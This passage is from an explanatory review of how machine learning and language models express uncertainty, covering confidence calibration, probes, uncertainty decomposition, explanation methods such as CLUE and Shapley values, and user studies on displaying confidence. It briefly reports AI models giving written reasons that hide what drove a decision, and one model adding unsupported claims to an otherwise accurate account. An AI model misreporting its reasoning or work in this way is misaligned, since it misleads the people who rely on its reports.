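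Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but with confidence measured by a probe, a small added component that converts the model's internal activations into a number. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the change of method rather than the training.

Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They compared it with output consistency, which depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are:

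output consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Three invented cases with four options show how the two can differ:

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 for the correct option, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
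| 0.25 for each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.97 for one wrong option, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the third case, a confidence value that tracks accuracy would be very low, while one that tracks consistency would be the same as in the first case.

On unfamiliar medical topics, trained confidence mostly followed consistency. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on many questions to which this model reliably gave the same wrong answer. Predicted accuracy also never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although true accuracy was often close to zero.

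Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's trained confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test questions, which were calculations of slightly different difficulty. To check, they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, where confidence again followed consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency.

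On familiar topics, a model can learn from its results which questions it tends to get right. On a new topic it has no such record, and the best available substitute is how concentrated its probabilities are. This often works, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually correct. It fails when training has left the model with a firmly held false belief. The ensemble in the previous section failed in the same way. Its members had all learned to use the postcode, so they agreed on the wrong answer.

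Good calibration on a developer's own test questions may therefore reflect the model's familiarity with those topics, and may not transfer to a new field. The experiments used small models that answered without writing out any reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

### Signals inside the network

If repeated answers cannot reveal a consistent error, the network's internal activations might. Liang and colleagues distinguish four points at which uncertainty can be observed in a language model. In the order of the computation, these are:

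1. the contributions that individual parts of the network make to its internal state,
2. the internal state itself,
3. the probabilities of the next token,
4. the distribution over meanings, which semantic entropy uses.

Each point depends entirely on the ones before it, and each step discards some information. The last step, for example, discards differences in wording. The classification describes where uncertainty can be measured, not what causes it.

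To find out whether the discarded information matters, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct, using the signals available at each point. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Signals used | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities added | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
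| Internal state added | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Contributions of individual parts added | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

TriviaQA and PopQA are collections of factual questions with free-text answers, while MMLU is multiple-choice. The meanings of the answers alone predict correctness well, and adding internal signals improves the prediction by a few points on the free-text questions and about one point on MMLU. The gains were mostly smaller on two other models. The internal state helped most with confident errors, so for at least some of these errors it contains evidence that the answers don't.

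Yax and colleagues are more pessimistic and suggest that consistent errors may be impossible to detect from a model's internal signals, because a false belief can produce the same signal as a true one. The two results are compatible if some confident errors are firm false beliefs and others involve doubt that the final answer leaves out. Neither study measured how common each kind is. A probe also requires access to the network and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and it may work less well on unfamiliar topics.

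### Questions with several answers or none

A language model may also be uncertain because of the question. To separate the possible reasons for uncertainty, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer ("Which side supported Charles I in the English Civil War?"), one has several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer without clarification ("Which side supported him in the war?").

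When a question has several valid answers, a model that knows them all will divide its probability among them. Its answers then vary, and methods that rely on agreement between answers or on token probabilities wrongly treat this as doubt. Vague questions can lead to the opposite failure, in which a model settles on one reading and appears certain.

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 methods on five models, four open ones and GPT-4.1. They measured how well each method's ranking helps when a user rejects the least certain answers, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. For a vague question, only a request for clarification counted as correct. Four of the methods gave these results, averaged over the models:

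| Method | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with vague questions | All three types mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Stated confidence was the best of these four methods on questions with one valid answer but by far the worst on questions with several. Every method became less accurate when a question had more than one reason for uncertainty. According to Goloburda and colleagues' summary, Tomov and colleagues found that such methods can become almost as bad as random ordering when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and gave a theoretical explanation.

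Most tests contain only clear questions with one answer, so they overestimate how well a confidence value works in ordinary use. Users also cannot tell from a single number what to do next. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that the model lacks a fact and should look it up, that two answers are equally good and no action is needed, or that the question is unclear and the user should clarify it.

### Does stated confidence match internal signals and behaviour?

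Stated confidence is text that a model generates, so it can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model's internal probabilities. This probably happened in the Confidence Bench test, whose prompt explained that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options". On the supposedly unanswerable questions, the better models tended to give exactly 25, although they answered far more than a quarter correctly. The options may have hinted at the answers, but the human volunteer got only 28% of these questions right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues accept that the stated numbers may partly reflect the instructions rather than the model's own uncertainty.

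A direct test would compare a model's stated confidence with an internal signal for the same answers. In the small models that Yax and colleagues used, stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, while a trained probe predicted accuracy fairly well, which suggests that stated confidence and internal signals can differ widely. But training also changed the networks, so the probe did not simply read out information that the original models had failed to report. Internal probabilities are also an imperfect reference. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite 2024 research by Kapoor and colleagues in which training on human feedback distorted these probabilities.

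Another approach is to check whether a model acts in line with its stated confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining scores zero. Answering with a probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model that states 60% confidence and answers anyway is inconsistent, as is one that states 90% and declines. Yax and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Kumaran in which stated confidence tended to match a model's choice between answering and opting out. Such a match shows that stated confidence is connected to behaviour, but both can be out of line with the model's actual accuracy.

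The data-room test offers a case where they came apart. A model could stop searching and answer when it was ready, or continue until its search budget ran out and it had to answer. With the whole folder, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98 times before the limit and 25 times after reaching it:

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search limit | 98 | 86 | 88% |
| After reaching the limit | 25 | 11 | 44% |

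Only five of these 123 answers had a confidence below 90, so at least 20 of the 25 forced answers had a confidence of 90 or more. Fewer than half of the 25 were right. Knowing that the model had run out of searches would have warned a user better than its stated confidence did. Accuracy fell less for Fable 5, from 87% before the limit to 72% after it. The forced answers may have been to harder questions, but a useful confidence value should be lower for those.

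### Is the reasoning beside the answer faithful?

Many language models also write out reasons for their answers. These reasons need to be tested separately from the confidence, because either can be good while the other is bad.

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model approves one application, gives "low debt" as the reason and reports 90% confidence. The lender changes only the postcode and resubmits the application. This time the model rejects it and gives "short employment history" as the reason, with the same 90% confidence. The postcode changed the decision but neither explanation mentions it, so the written reasons are not faithful. A calibration test would not detect this, since 90% of the model's assessments might still be correct. Conversely, a model might accurately describe how it reached its decisions but report 99% confidence each time and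 be right only half the time.

This test can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. Even if changing the postcode makes no difference, the model may rely on the applicant's name or another feature that the lender has not changed.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs in a simple formal language, so that a program could check every step and find the first mistake. Models often wrote invalid steps and then rejected the same steps when the researchers presented them separately. Even the strongest models did this. A step in a model's written reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign of what the model would accept as valid in another context.

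That finding concerns validity and coherence, which are different from faithfulness. An invalid step may accurately record a faulty computation, and a flawless proof may have played no part in producing the answer it accompanies. A reader who finds no mistakes in the reasoning has good grounds for accepting a mathematical result, because a valid proof is enough to establish it. The reasons given for a diagnosis or a loan decision rarely establish that it is correct, so it still matters whether the model based its answer on them.

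Explanations can also be false. Sánchez used Fable 5 to help prepare his paper and reports that it combined accurate tables of results with three unsupported claims about how the study worked. One was that the study had not tested questions requiring many linked documents, when it had. The accurate and invented parts did not differ in tone, and he noticed the problem only because the account was inconsistent. This is a single incident and doesn't show how often such errors happen.

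### Tracing each claim to its source

Because of such cases, Sánchez proposes that every claim in an answer should come with a "receipt", a link to the specific evidence for it. An answer about whether the fund may buy more of an investment would link to the version of the rules in force on the day of the meeting, the clause that limits the size of a holding, and the page with the fund's current value. The person who signs the decision could check each link before signing.

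Sánchez distinguishes a receipt from an ordinary citation, which a model can attach to a claim that the cited document does not support. A receipt must link to a fixed copy of a document that other people can open, and they must be able to confirm that the passage supports the claim. He adds that they should also be able to run the software that produced the link.

Checking the links doesn't require confidence values or the model's account of its reasoning, but it doesn't replace them either. As Sánchez acknowledges, a receipt identifies the evidence for an answer but doesn't show why the model gave that answer. In the loan example, the link to the applicant's debt records would be genuine even though the postcode had decided the outcome.

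A complete set of links can also support a wrong answer. The clause might come from a real set of rules that had been replaced before the meeting. Every link would then pass inspection, and readers would notice the error only if they knew to look for the newer version. Sánchez has not yet tested whether requiring such links makes models more accurate.

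## Can a model's uncertainty itself be explained?

A doctor who learns that a model is only 55% confident in a diagnosis will want to know what makes the patient's case difficult. She can't learn this from the confidence value, because it does not identify the process that produced it. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining the uncertainty itself.

### A similar case on which the model would be sure

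An ordinary counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would alter the model's answer. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look instead for a small change that would make the model confident. Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), minimises

L = H(y | x) + d(x, x₀)

Here x₀ is the original input, x the altered one, H the entropy of the model's prediction for x, and d a weighted distance between the two inputs.

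The tumour model from an earlier section, which turns a measurement x into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), can illustrate this. Suppose a patient's measurement is 0.2 and the distance has a weight of 0.2:

| Measurement | Probability of a tumour | Entropy | Weighted distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (original) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
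| 2 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The lowest total is at x = 2, but all the training measurements lay between −1 and 1, so there may be no patient with that value. The problem is worse with images, because small changes to many pixels can make a classifier confident without making the picture clearer to a person.

CLUE avoids such inputs with a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress inputs into a short code and rebuild them. The search has four steps:

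1. Convert the original input into its code.
2. Rebuild an input from the code and calculate the classifier's entropy for it.
3. Add the distance from the original, and adjust the code slightly to lower the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 35 times, then show the user how the final input differs from the original.

The second network has learned to produce realistic inputs, so the search tends to stay among them. For one ambiguous handwritten digit, the search found a plausible digit with a clearer lower half.

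The altered input can change the model's answer. In the table, measurements of −1 and 1 lower the entropy by the same amount, but at −1 the model would answer "no tumour". The method has an optional term that penalises changes to the answer, but Antorán and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

They tested whether people could use these explanations to predict when a model would be unsure. One question used the COMPAS dataset on reoffending. The model was unsure about a white man under 25 who was charged with a misdemeanour, had one prior conviction and had reoffended before. It was sure about an African-American man in the same age group, with the same charge, who had no prior convictions and had not reoffended before. Participants were asked whether it would be sure about a Hispanic man with the second man's record.

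Four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning each answered 18 questions of this kind. The groups differed only in how the researchers had chosen the confident example:

| Source of the confident example | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by other people | 62% |
| Chosen at random | 62% |
| One step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest | 53% |

The advantage is large, but the study covered only two datasets, and predicting a model's uncertainty is not the same as making better decisions with it. Results were more mixed in an automated comparison, which weighed the uncertainty each method removed against the size of the change. CLUE scored best in four of ten tests against two alternatives, including both tests on handwritten digits, the most complex data. It did less well on several small tables of data.

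### Which features contribute to the uncertainty?

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, divide the uncertainty among the features of a case. They adapt the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players. To calculate it, one reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes some quantity v, and averages the result over all possible orders:

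φ_j = average of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features revealed before feature j. In an ordinary attribution, v is the model's expected prediction given the revealed features. In the version that Watson and colleagues use in their experiments, it is the expected entropy.

They illustrate the difference with an outcome that follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z, where X and Z each vary evenly between 0 and 1. X might be the dose of a drug and Z how irregularly a patient takes it. These are the attributions for two patients on the same dose:

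| | Prediction | Prediction due to X | Prediction due to Z | Entropy due to X | Entropy due to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0.9, Z = 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0 | 0 | −1.30 |
| X = 0.9, Z = 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0 | 0 | +0.89 |

The average prediction is 0.5, so the dose accounts for the whole difference of 0.40 in both cases. An ordinary attribution would be identical for the two patients, although the second patient's outcome has nine times the spread. The entropy of a normal distribution is ln Z plus a constant, and the average of ln Z is −1, so the entropy attributed to Z is ln Z + 1. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) develops the approach further and points out that each choice of v answers a different question.

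To test the method, Watson and colleagues added a little noise to one randomly chosen feature in each of four datasets. The entropy attributions clearly singled out the altered feature, even though its values rarely left the range of the training data. In another experiment, they generated data with ten features, five of which determined the average outcome and the other five its spread. Ordinary attributions were close to zero for the features that determined the spread, and uncertainty attributions were close to zero for those that determined the average. When they deleted half of the data at random, the uncertainty attributions still ranked the relevant features above the irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.68.

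In these experiments, the researchers knew the source of the uncertainty because they had created it. Elsewhere, they could only judge whether the result looked reasonable. For example, in a film review that was hard for the model to classify, the method highlighted the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

### Conflicting evidence in fact-checking

For a language model, the source of uncertainty may be a disagreement between documents. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, gave open models a claim and two pieces of evidence, and asked whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. Their method has three steps:

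1. Calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts.
2. Use the model's attention weights, which control how much each word influences the processing of others, to find pairs of related phrases in the claim and the evidence. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. Give the three most important pairs to the first model and ask it to explain how they affect its certainty. An optional addition increases the model's attention to these phrases as it writes.

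To measure faithfulness, the team inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input. They recorded how much each one changed the entropy and whether the explanation mentioned it. A faithful explanation should mention the words that matter more often than those that don't. The score is the correlation between the two, from −1 to 1:

| Model | Dataset | Simple prompt | With phrase pairs | With added attention |
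|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

A simple prompt to point out conflicting or supporting passages produced explanations that mentioned influential words less often than unimportant ones. The new method reversed this in every setting, but the correlations are very weak. Even with a correlation of 0.102, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the word's effect on the entropy.

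Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the simple prompt and two from versions of the new method. One of the two new explanations came first for overall quality 68% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from random ranking. The new explanations did somewhat better than chance on helpfulness (73%) and avoiding redundancy (76%). Raters slightly preferred the version without added attention, although it was less faithful.

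Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (how coherent and understandable it appears) and its utility (whether it helps people achieve their goals). The rankings mostly measure plausibility. The method also covers only doubt that arises when two passages conflict, but a model may also be uncertain because evidence is missing or because it lacks background knowledge.

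### Using uncertainty to choose an explanation

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the two kinds of uncertainty to decide what to show a user. Their rule has three outcomes:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the usual explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training on such cases.
- If epistemic uncertainty is low and aleatoric uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual explanation.
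- If both are low, give a feature attribution.

The first outcome is thought to arise because an explanation describes the model, and there is little worth describing where the model has seen little data. Aleatoric uncertainty tends to be high where the classes overlap, so a similar case with a different label is close by and provides an easily attainable counterfactual. In the same region, a slight change in the input can alter the order of the most important features, which makes attributions less stable.

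To test the second and third outcomes, Zhu and colleagues estimated uncertainty in several ways on ten small datasets. This table averages their correlations over the datasets:

| Estimate of aleatoric uncertainty | Correlation with distance to the counterfactual | Correlation with instability of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −0.69 | 0.21 |
| Distance to the centre of each class | −0.40 | 0.20 |
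| Standard ensemble | −0.18 | 0.32 |

All the averages have the expected sign, but most are modest. The strongest correlation may partly result from how the two measures are defined, because the nearest-neighbour estimate is high when nearby training cases have different labels, and the counterfactual is the nearest training case with a different label from the prediction. With the standard ensemble, the correlation with distance had the wrong sign on two of the ten datasets.

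Withholding the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised the correlation with unstable attributions from 0.21 to 0.43 for the nearest-neighbour estimate, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.27 for the ensemble. The other evidence for withholding explanations is mostly examples, such as a glass sample unlike anything in the training data, whose attribution made little sense.

### Can "too little data" be told from "a noisy case"?

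Zhu and colleagues' rule works only if the two estimates measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* by applying the standard entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet. For every method, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45.

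A simple calculation suggests one reason for the rest. Suppose the two members of an ensemble always differ by the same amount, 1, in the raw score that they turn into a probability:

| Members' scores | Members' probabilities | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Disagreement ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.92 and 0.97 | 0.200 | 0.006 |

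The members' scores differ by the same amount in both cases, but near the decision boundary that difference produces five times as much disagreement. The two estimates therefore rise and fall together.

There are also objections to the measure in principle. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that disagreement, measured this way, is not highest under complete ignorance. For two outcomes, one could represent ignorance by an ensemble in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. Its disagreement is only 0.19, compared with 0.69 for an ensemble in which half the members are certain of one outcome and half are certain of the other.

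*An Isotropic Approach* uses variances instead of entropies and cites research according to which this avoids the flaw. In this example, however, the variance is also lower under ignorance (0.08) than for the divided ensemble (0.25). Variances also still depend on the decision boundary. For the two cases in the table, the variances of the members' probabilities are 0.015 and 0.0005, an even larger difference.

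In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that when all members of an ensemble share a systematic error, the ensemble overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. For example, if every member fits a straight line to a curved relationship, they all miss the data in the same way, and the misses look like noise. The ensemble of loan models that all relied on the postcode had this fault, so someone who acted on its estimates would have concluded that more data could not help.

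Another paper with the short title *Position* (2025), this one on language-model agents, reviews evidence from practical tasks. Aleatoric uncertainty estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human annotators as well as aleatoric ones did. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. Larger models may add another difficulty, since *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites studies in which the epistemic estimate shrank as models grew, even when gaps in the training data remained.

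Other researchers have responded by estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately instead of splitting one quantity. Mucsányi and colleagues found one pair of estimators with a correlation of only 0.15. One estimator was the uncertainty of an ordinary network, and the other measured how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. However, they had tuned the second estimator to detect distorted images, and its advantage disappeared when they made the distortion slightly stronger.

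*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) goes further by training one part of a network to predict the model's errors and another to learn how ambiguous the labels are. This greatly reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without making the models less accurate. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports similar results for networks that first predict human-readable concepts and then a label. The epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions, and the aleatoric estimate was higher where people disagreed.

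These results suggest that developers can separate the two kinds of uncertainty when they have the right data. A hospital would need several doctors' opinions on each training image, and it would have to accept their disagreement as its measure of noise. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also points out that the literature still contains many competing definitions of both kinds, so there is no agreed standard for judging such attempts. With an ordinary ensemble, a message such as "the model lacks data on patients like this" is a hypothesis that developers should check, for example by counting similar patients in the training data.

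### How stable are explanations?

Explanations are themselves estimates. LIME fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so its explanation can change with the copies it draws. Suppose the weights of income and debt would be 0.30 and 0.25 with unlimited copies, and that with 100 copies each weight has an independent random error of about 0.05. Debt would then appear more important than income in roughly 24% of runs. With 10,000 copies, the errors would shrink to about 0.005 and the order would almost never change.

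A user who gets only one explanation can't see this variation. Zhu and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues that gives attributions with confidence intervals, which would show that the order of income and debt is uncertain. More copies make the explanation more stable, but they can't correct a linear model that describes the classifier poorly.

A language model's explanations can vary with the wording of a question. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) studied this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, using three early OpenAI models and 100 questions from each of five datasets. They asked each model for either a list of the most important words or step-by-step reasoning, and for its confidence in that explanation. The stated confidence averaged 94% and was usually close to 100%, so it did not help distinguish good explanations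 from bad ones.

The team then compared explanations across ten paraphrases of each question, and across five randomly sampled answers to the same wording. For explanations that list words, one measure is the share of the top three words that keep the same position. If a model lists "Steven, fewer, peaches" for one wording and "Steven, peaches, fewer" for another, the agreement is one third, even though the words are the same.

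Explanations tended to be more faithful on datasets where they were more consistent. But each comparison covers only five datasets, and one of them did not fit the pattern for step-by-step reasoning. Tanneru and colleagues also report that explanations were more consistent when the answer was correct, but their significance tests support this only weakly. The difference was significant in none of ten comparisons for GPT-3.5 and in four of ten for InstructGPT. Both models are now several generations old.

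A model's explanations can also be consistent without being faithful. For example, a model that decides by postcode could give "low debt" as its reason however the question is worded.

### What about confident decisions?

Methods that explain uncertainty have little to explain when a model is confident. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.999, its entropy is 0.008, so CLUE can lower it by at most 0.008, and changing the input has almost no benefit.

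Such methods can miss a feature that reverses the prediction. In the COVID-19 networks described earlier, swapping a small marker on an X-ray could reverse the diagnosis by changing a probability of 0.001 to 0.999, but the entropy is about 0.008 at both probabilities. An attribution that compares the two entropies would give the marker almost no weight, while an ordinary attribution of the prediction would give it nearly all.

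Antorán and colleagues accept this limit and recommend ordinary feature attributions when a model is confident. Zhu and colleagues' rule also calls for them when both kinds of uncertainty are low. A confident decision based on a shortcut therefore gets the same explanation as it would without an uncertainty estimate.

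## Do people decide better when they see a model's uncertainty?

Showing people a model's confidence usually changes how often they follow its advice, but only some experiments have found that their decisions become more accurate. Researchers also differ in whether they measure trust, appropriate reliance or accuracy. Trust is how much people believe in a model, which researchers measure by asking them or counting how often they follow it. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

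Showing a model's uncertainty can increase people's trust in the model without helping them spot its errors or make more accurate decisions. If the display leads a doctor to follow the model in every case, she accepts all of its errors, and her accuracy becomes the same as the model's, which may be higher or lower than hers was before.

### Confidence scores

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge whether people in an American census earned more than $50,000. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was correct on similar people. The team had checked that these values were well calibrated.

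Participants who did not see the model's confidence chose its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who did see it chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, even in a version where they had to hand over the case without knowing the model's prediction. Seeing the confidence therefore made their reliance more appropriate, but it did not significantly change their final accuracy.

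The likely reason is that participants had too little to add. They were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level, so overruling it when it was unsure didn't help on average. When it was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already.

An invented example shows how much depends on the person. Two analysts use the same model on 1,000 cases:

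| | Cases | Model correct | Analyst A correct | Analyst B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 500 | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Low confidence | 500 | 55% | 52% | 70% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 75% | 66% | 75% |

If an analyst uses the confidence level to choose between the model's answer and her own, the best accuracy she can reach is

Σ (share of cases at level b) × max(model's accuracy at b, analyst's accuracy at b)

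For analyst A this is 75%, which she could also get by always following the model. Analyst B can reach 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage like analyst B's by showing them marital status and hiding it from the model. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the model. The advantage may have been too small, since removing marital status lowered the model's accuracy on test data by only one percentage point.

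In a second experiment, nine people saw how much each attribute had contributed to the model's prediction, but not how confident the model was. They chose the model's answer about equally often at all confidence levels, as did people who had seen neither. Nine people are too few to rule out a small effect.

### Uncertainty as a means of persuasion

People who see a model's uncertainty should give less weight to its very uncertain estimates. Suppose someone estimates apartment rents with a typical error of $200, and their errors are independent of the model's. The best weighted average of the two estimates gives the model's estimate a weight of 86% if its typical error is $80, but only 39% if it is $250.

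McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, tested how people react to differences in a model's uncertainty. Their 95 participants, mainly students and researchers, estimated the rents of seven apartments and revised their estimates after seeing a model's. One group saw only the model's estimate. The other four also saw a curve showing the probability of each possible rent. The curve was a narrow bell for one group, a wide bell for another, lopsided for the third and two-peaked for the fourth.

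The groups that saw a curve ended up closer to the model's estimate than the group that did not. This was true even of the two-peaked curve, where the model's estimate fell between the peaks, at an unlikely rent. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty can persuade people to agree with a model, but the evidence is weak because the overall difference between the five groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

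The experiment also cannot show whether the curves made people more accurate. The researchers drew the curves by hand, and they awarded accuracy bonuses as if the model's estimate were the true rent, so being accurate meant agreeing with the model.

### Accuracy on similar past cases

A display can show how often the model was right on similar cases instead of how confident it is. Behzad and colleagues calculated these figures with their decision tree for predicting a model's errors, then tested them on 272 people who judged whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. One group worked without the model. The other four saw the model's prediction, either by itself or with one of three additions: its overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy on similar people.

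The model was right on 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the eight errors so that the confidence and the accuracy on similar people were appropriately low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. This table gives the average scores, and estimates how often a 37-year-old with eight correct answers in the ten practice cases would follow the model, according to the published regressions:

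| Information shown | Average score | Follows the model when it is right | When it is wrong and the figures are low | When it is wrong and the figures are high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 47% | 91% |

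Only the last two groups did significantly better than people who worked alone, by one or two correct answers out of 40. Most of the improvement over showing the prediction alone came from people following the model more often when it was right. When the model was wrong, people overruled it more often if the figures were low and less often if they were high, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

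The group that saw the model's confidence also did slightly better than the model alone, which was right on 80% of the cases. Working without the model's help, people in this experiment were nearly as accurate as the model, unlike those in the earlier income experiment, so they may have had more to contribute.

The team collected the data from the group without a model separately, which weakens the comparison. The advantage over the group that saw only the prediction was 3.5 percentage points for confidence and 2.5 points for accuracy on similar people. These differences have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

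In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang (2026), Behzad, the rest of that team and a hospital colleague apply what is evidently the same experiment to doctors. They claim that stating the model's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but giving its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the model was confident and wrong.

When the figures shown were misleadingly high, people who saw the model's accuracy on similar cases followed its errors more often than people who saw only its prediction. They did so slightly less often than people who saw the model's confidence, but that difference was not significant. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, so the experiment doesn't show how doctors would react to such figures.

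### Confidence that points the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examined misleading confidence more directly. Its 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, they saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice came from a script that was right on ten of the puzzles.

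The researchers called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence in correct advice or low confidence in wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Labels were calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven others. Advice with calibrated labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with miscalibrated labels raised it by only 2.

Miscalibrated labels led people to accept more wrong advice when the stated confidence was high and to reject more correct advice when it was low. The second effect was particularly strong. Among people whose first answer was wrong, an odds ratio for rejecting correct advice rather than accepting it rose from 0.54 with calibrated labels to 6.29 with miscalibrated ones.

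"Calibrated" usually describes a model's confidence across many cases, but Fregosi and colleagues apply the word to single cases. They would count every confident error as miscalibrated, even the few that a model calibrated in the usual sense is expected to make. Their result therefore shows how people react when a label is right or wrong about a particular case.

The experiment doesn't show how much people would gain from a calibrated model. All participants saw both kinds of label from the same script, whose high and low labels matched the truth only 8 times out of 15. Every group saw labels, so the experiment also cannot show whether labels are better than none. The finding does fit earlier research. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) cites work that found confidence scores help people rely on a model appropriately as long as the scores are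 well calibrated.

### Explaining why a model is unsure

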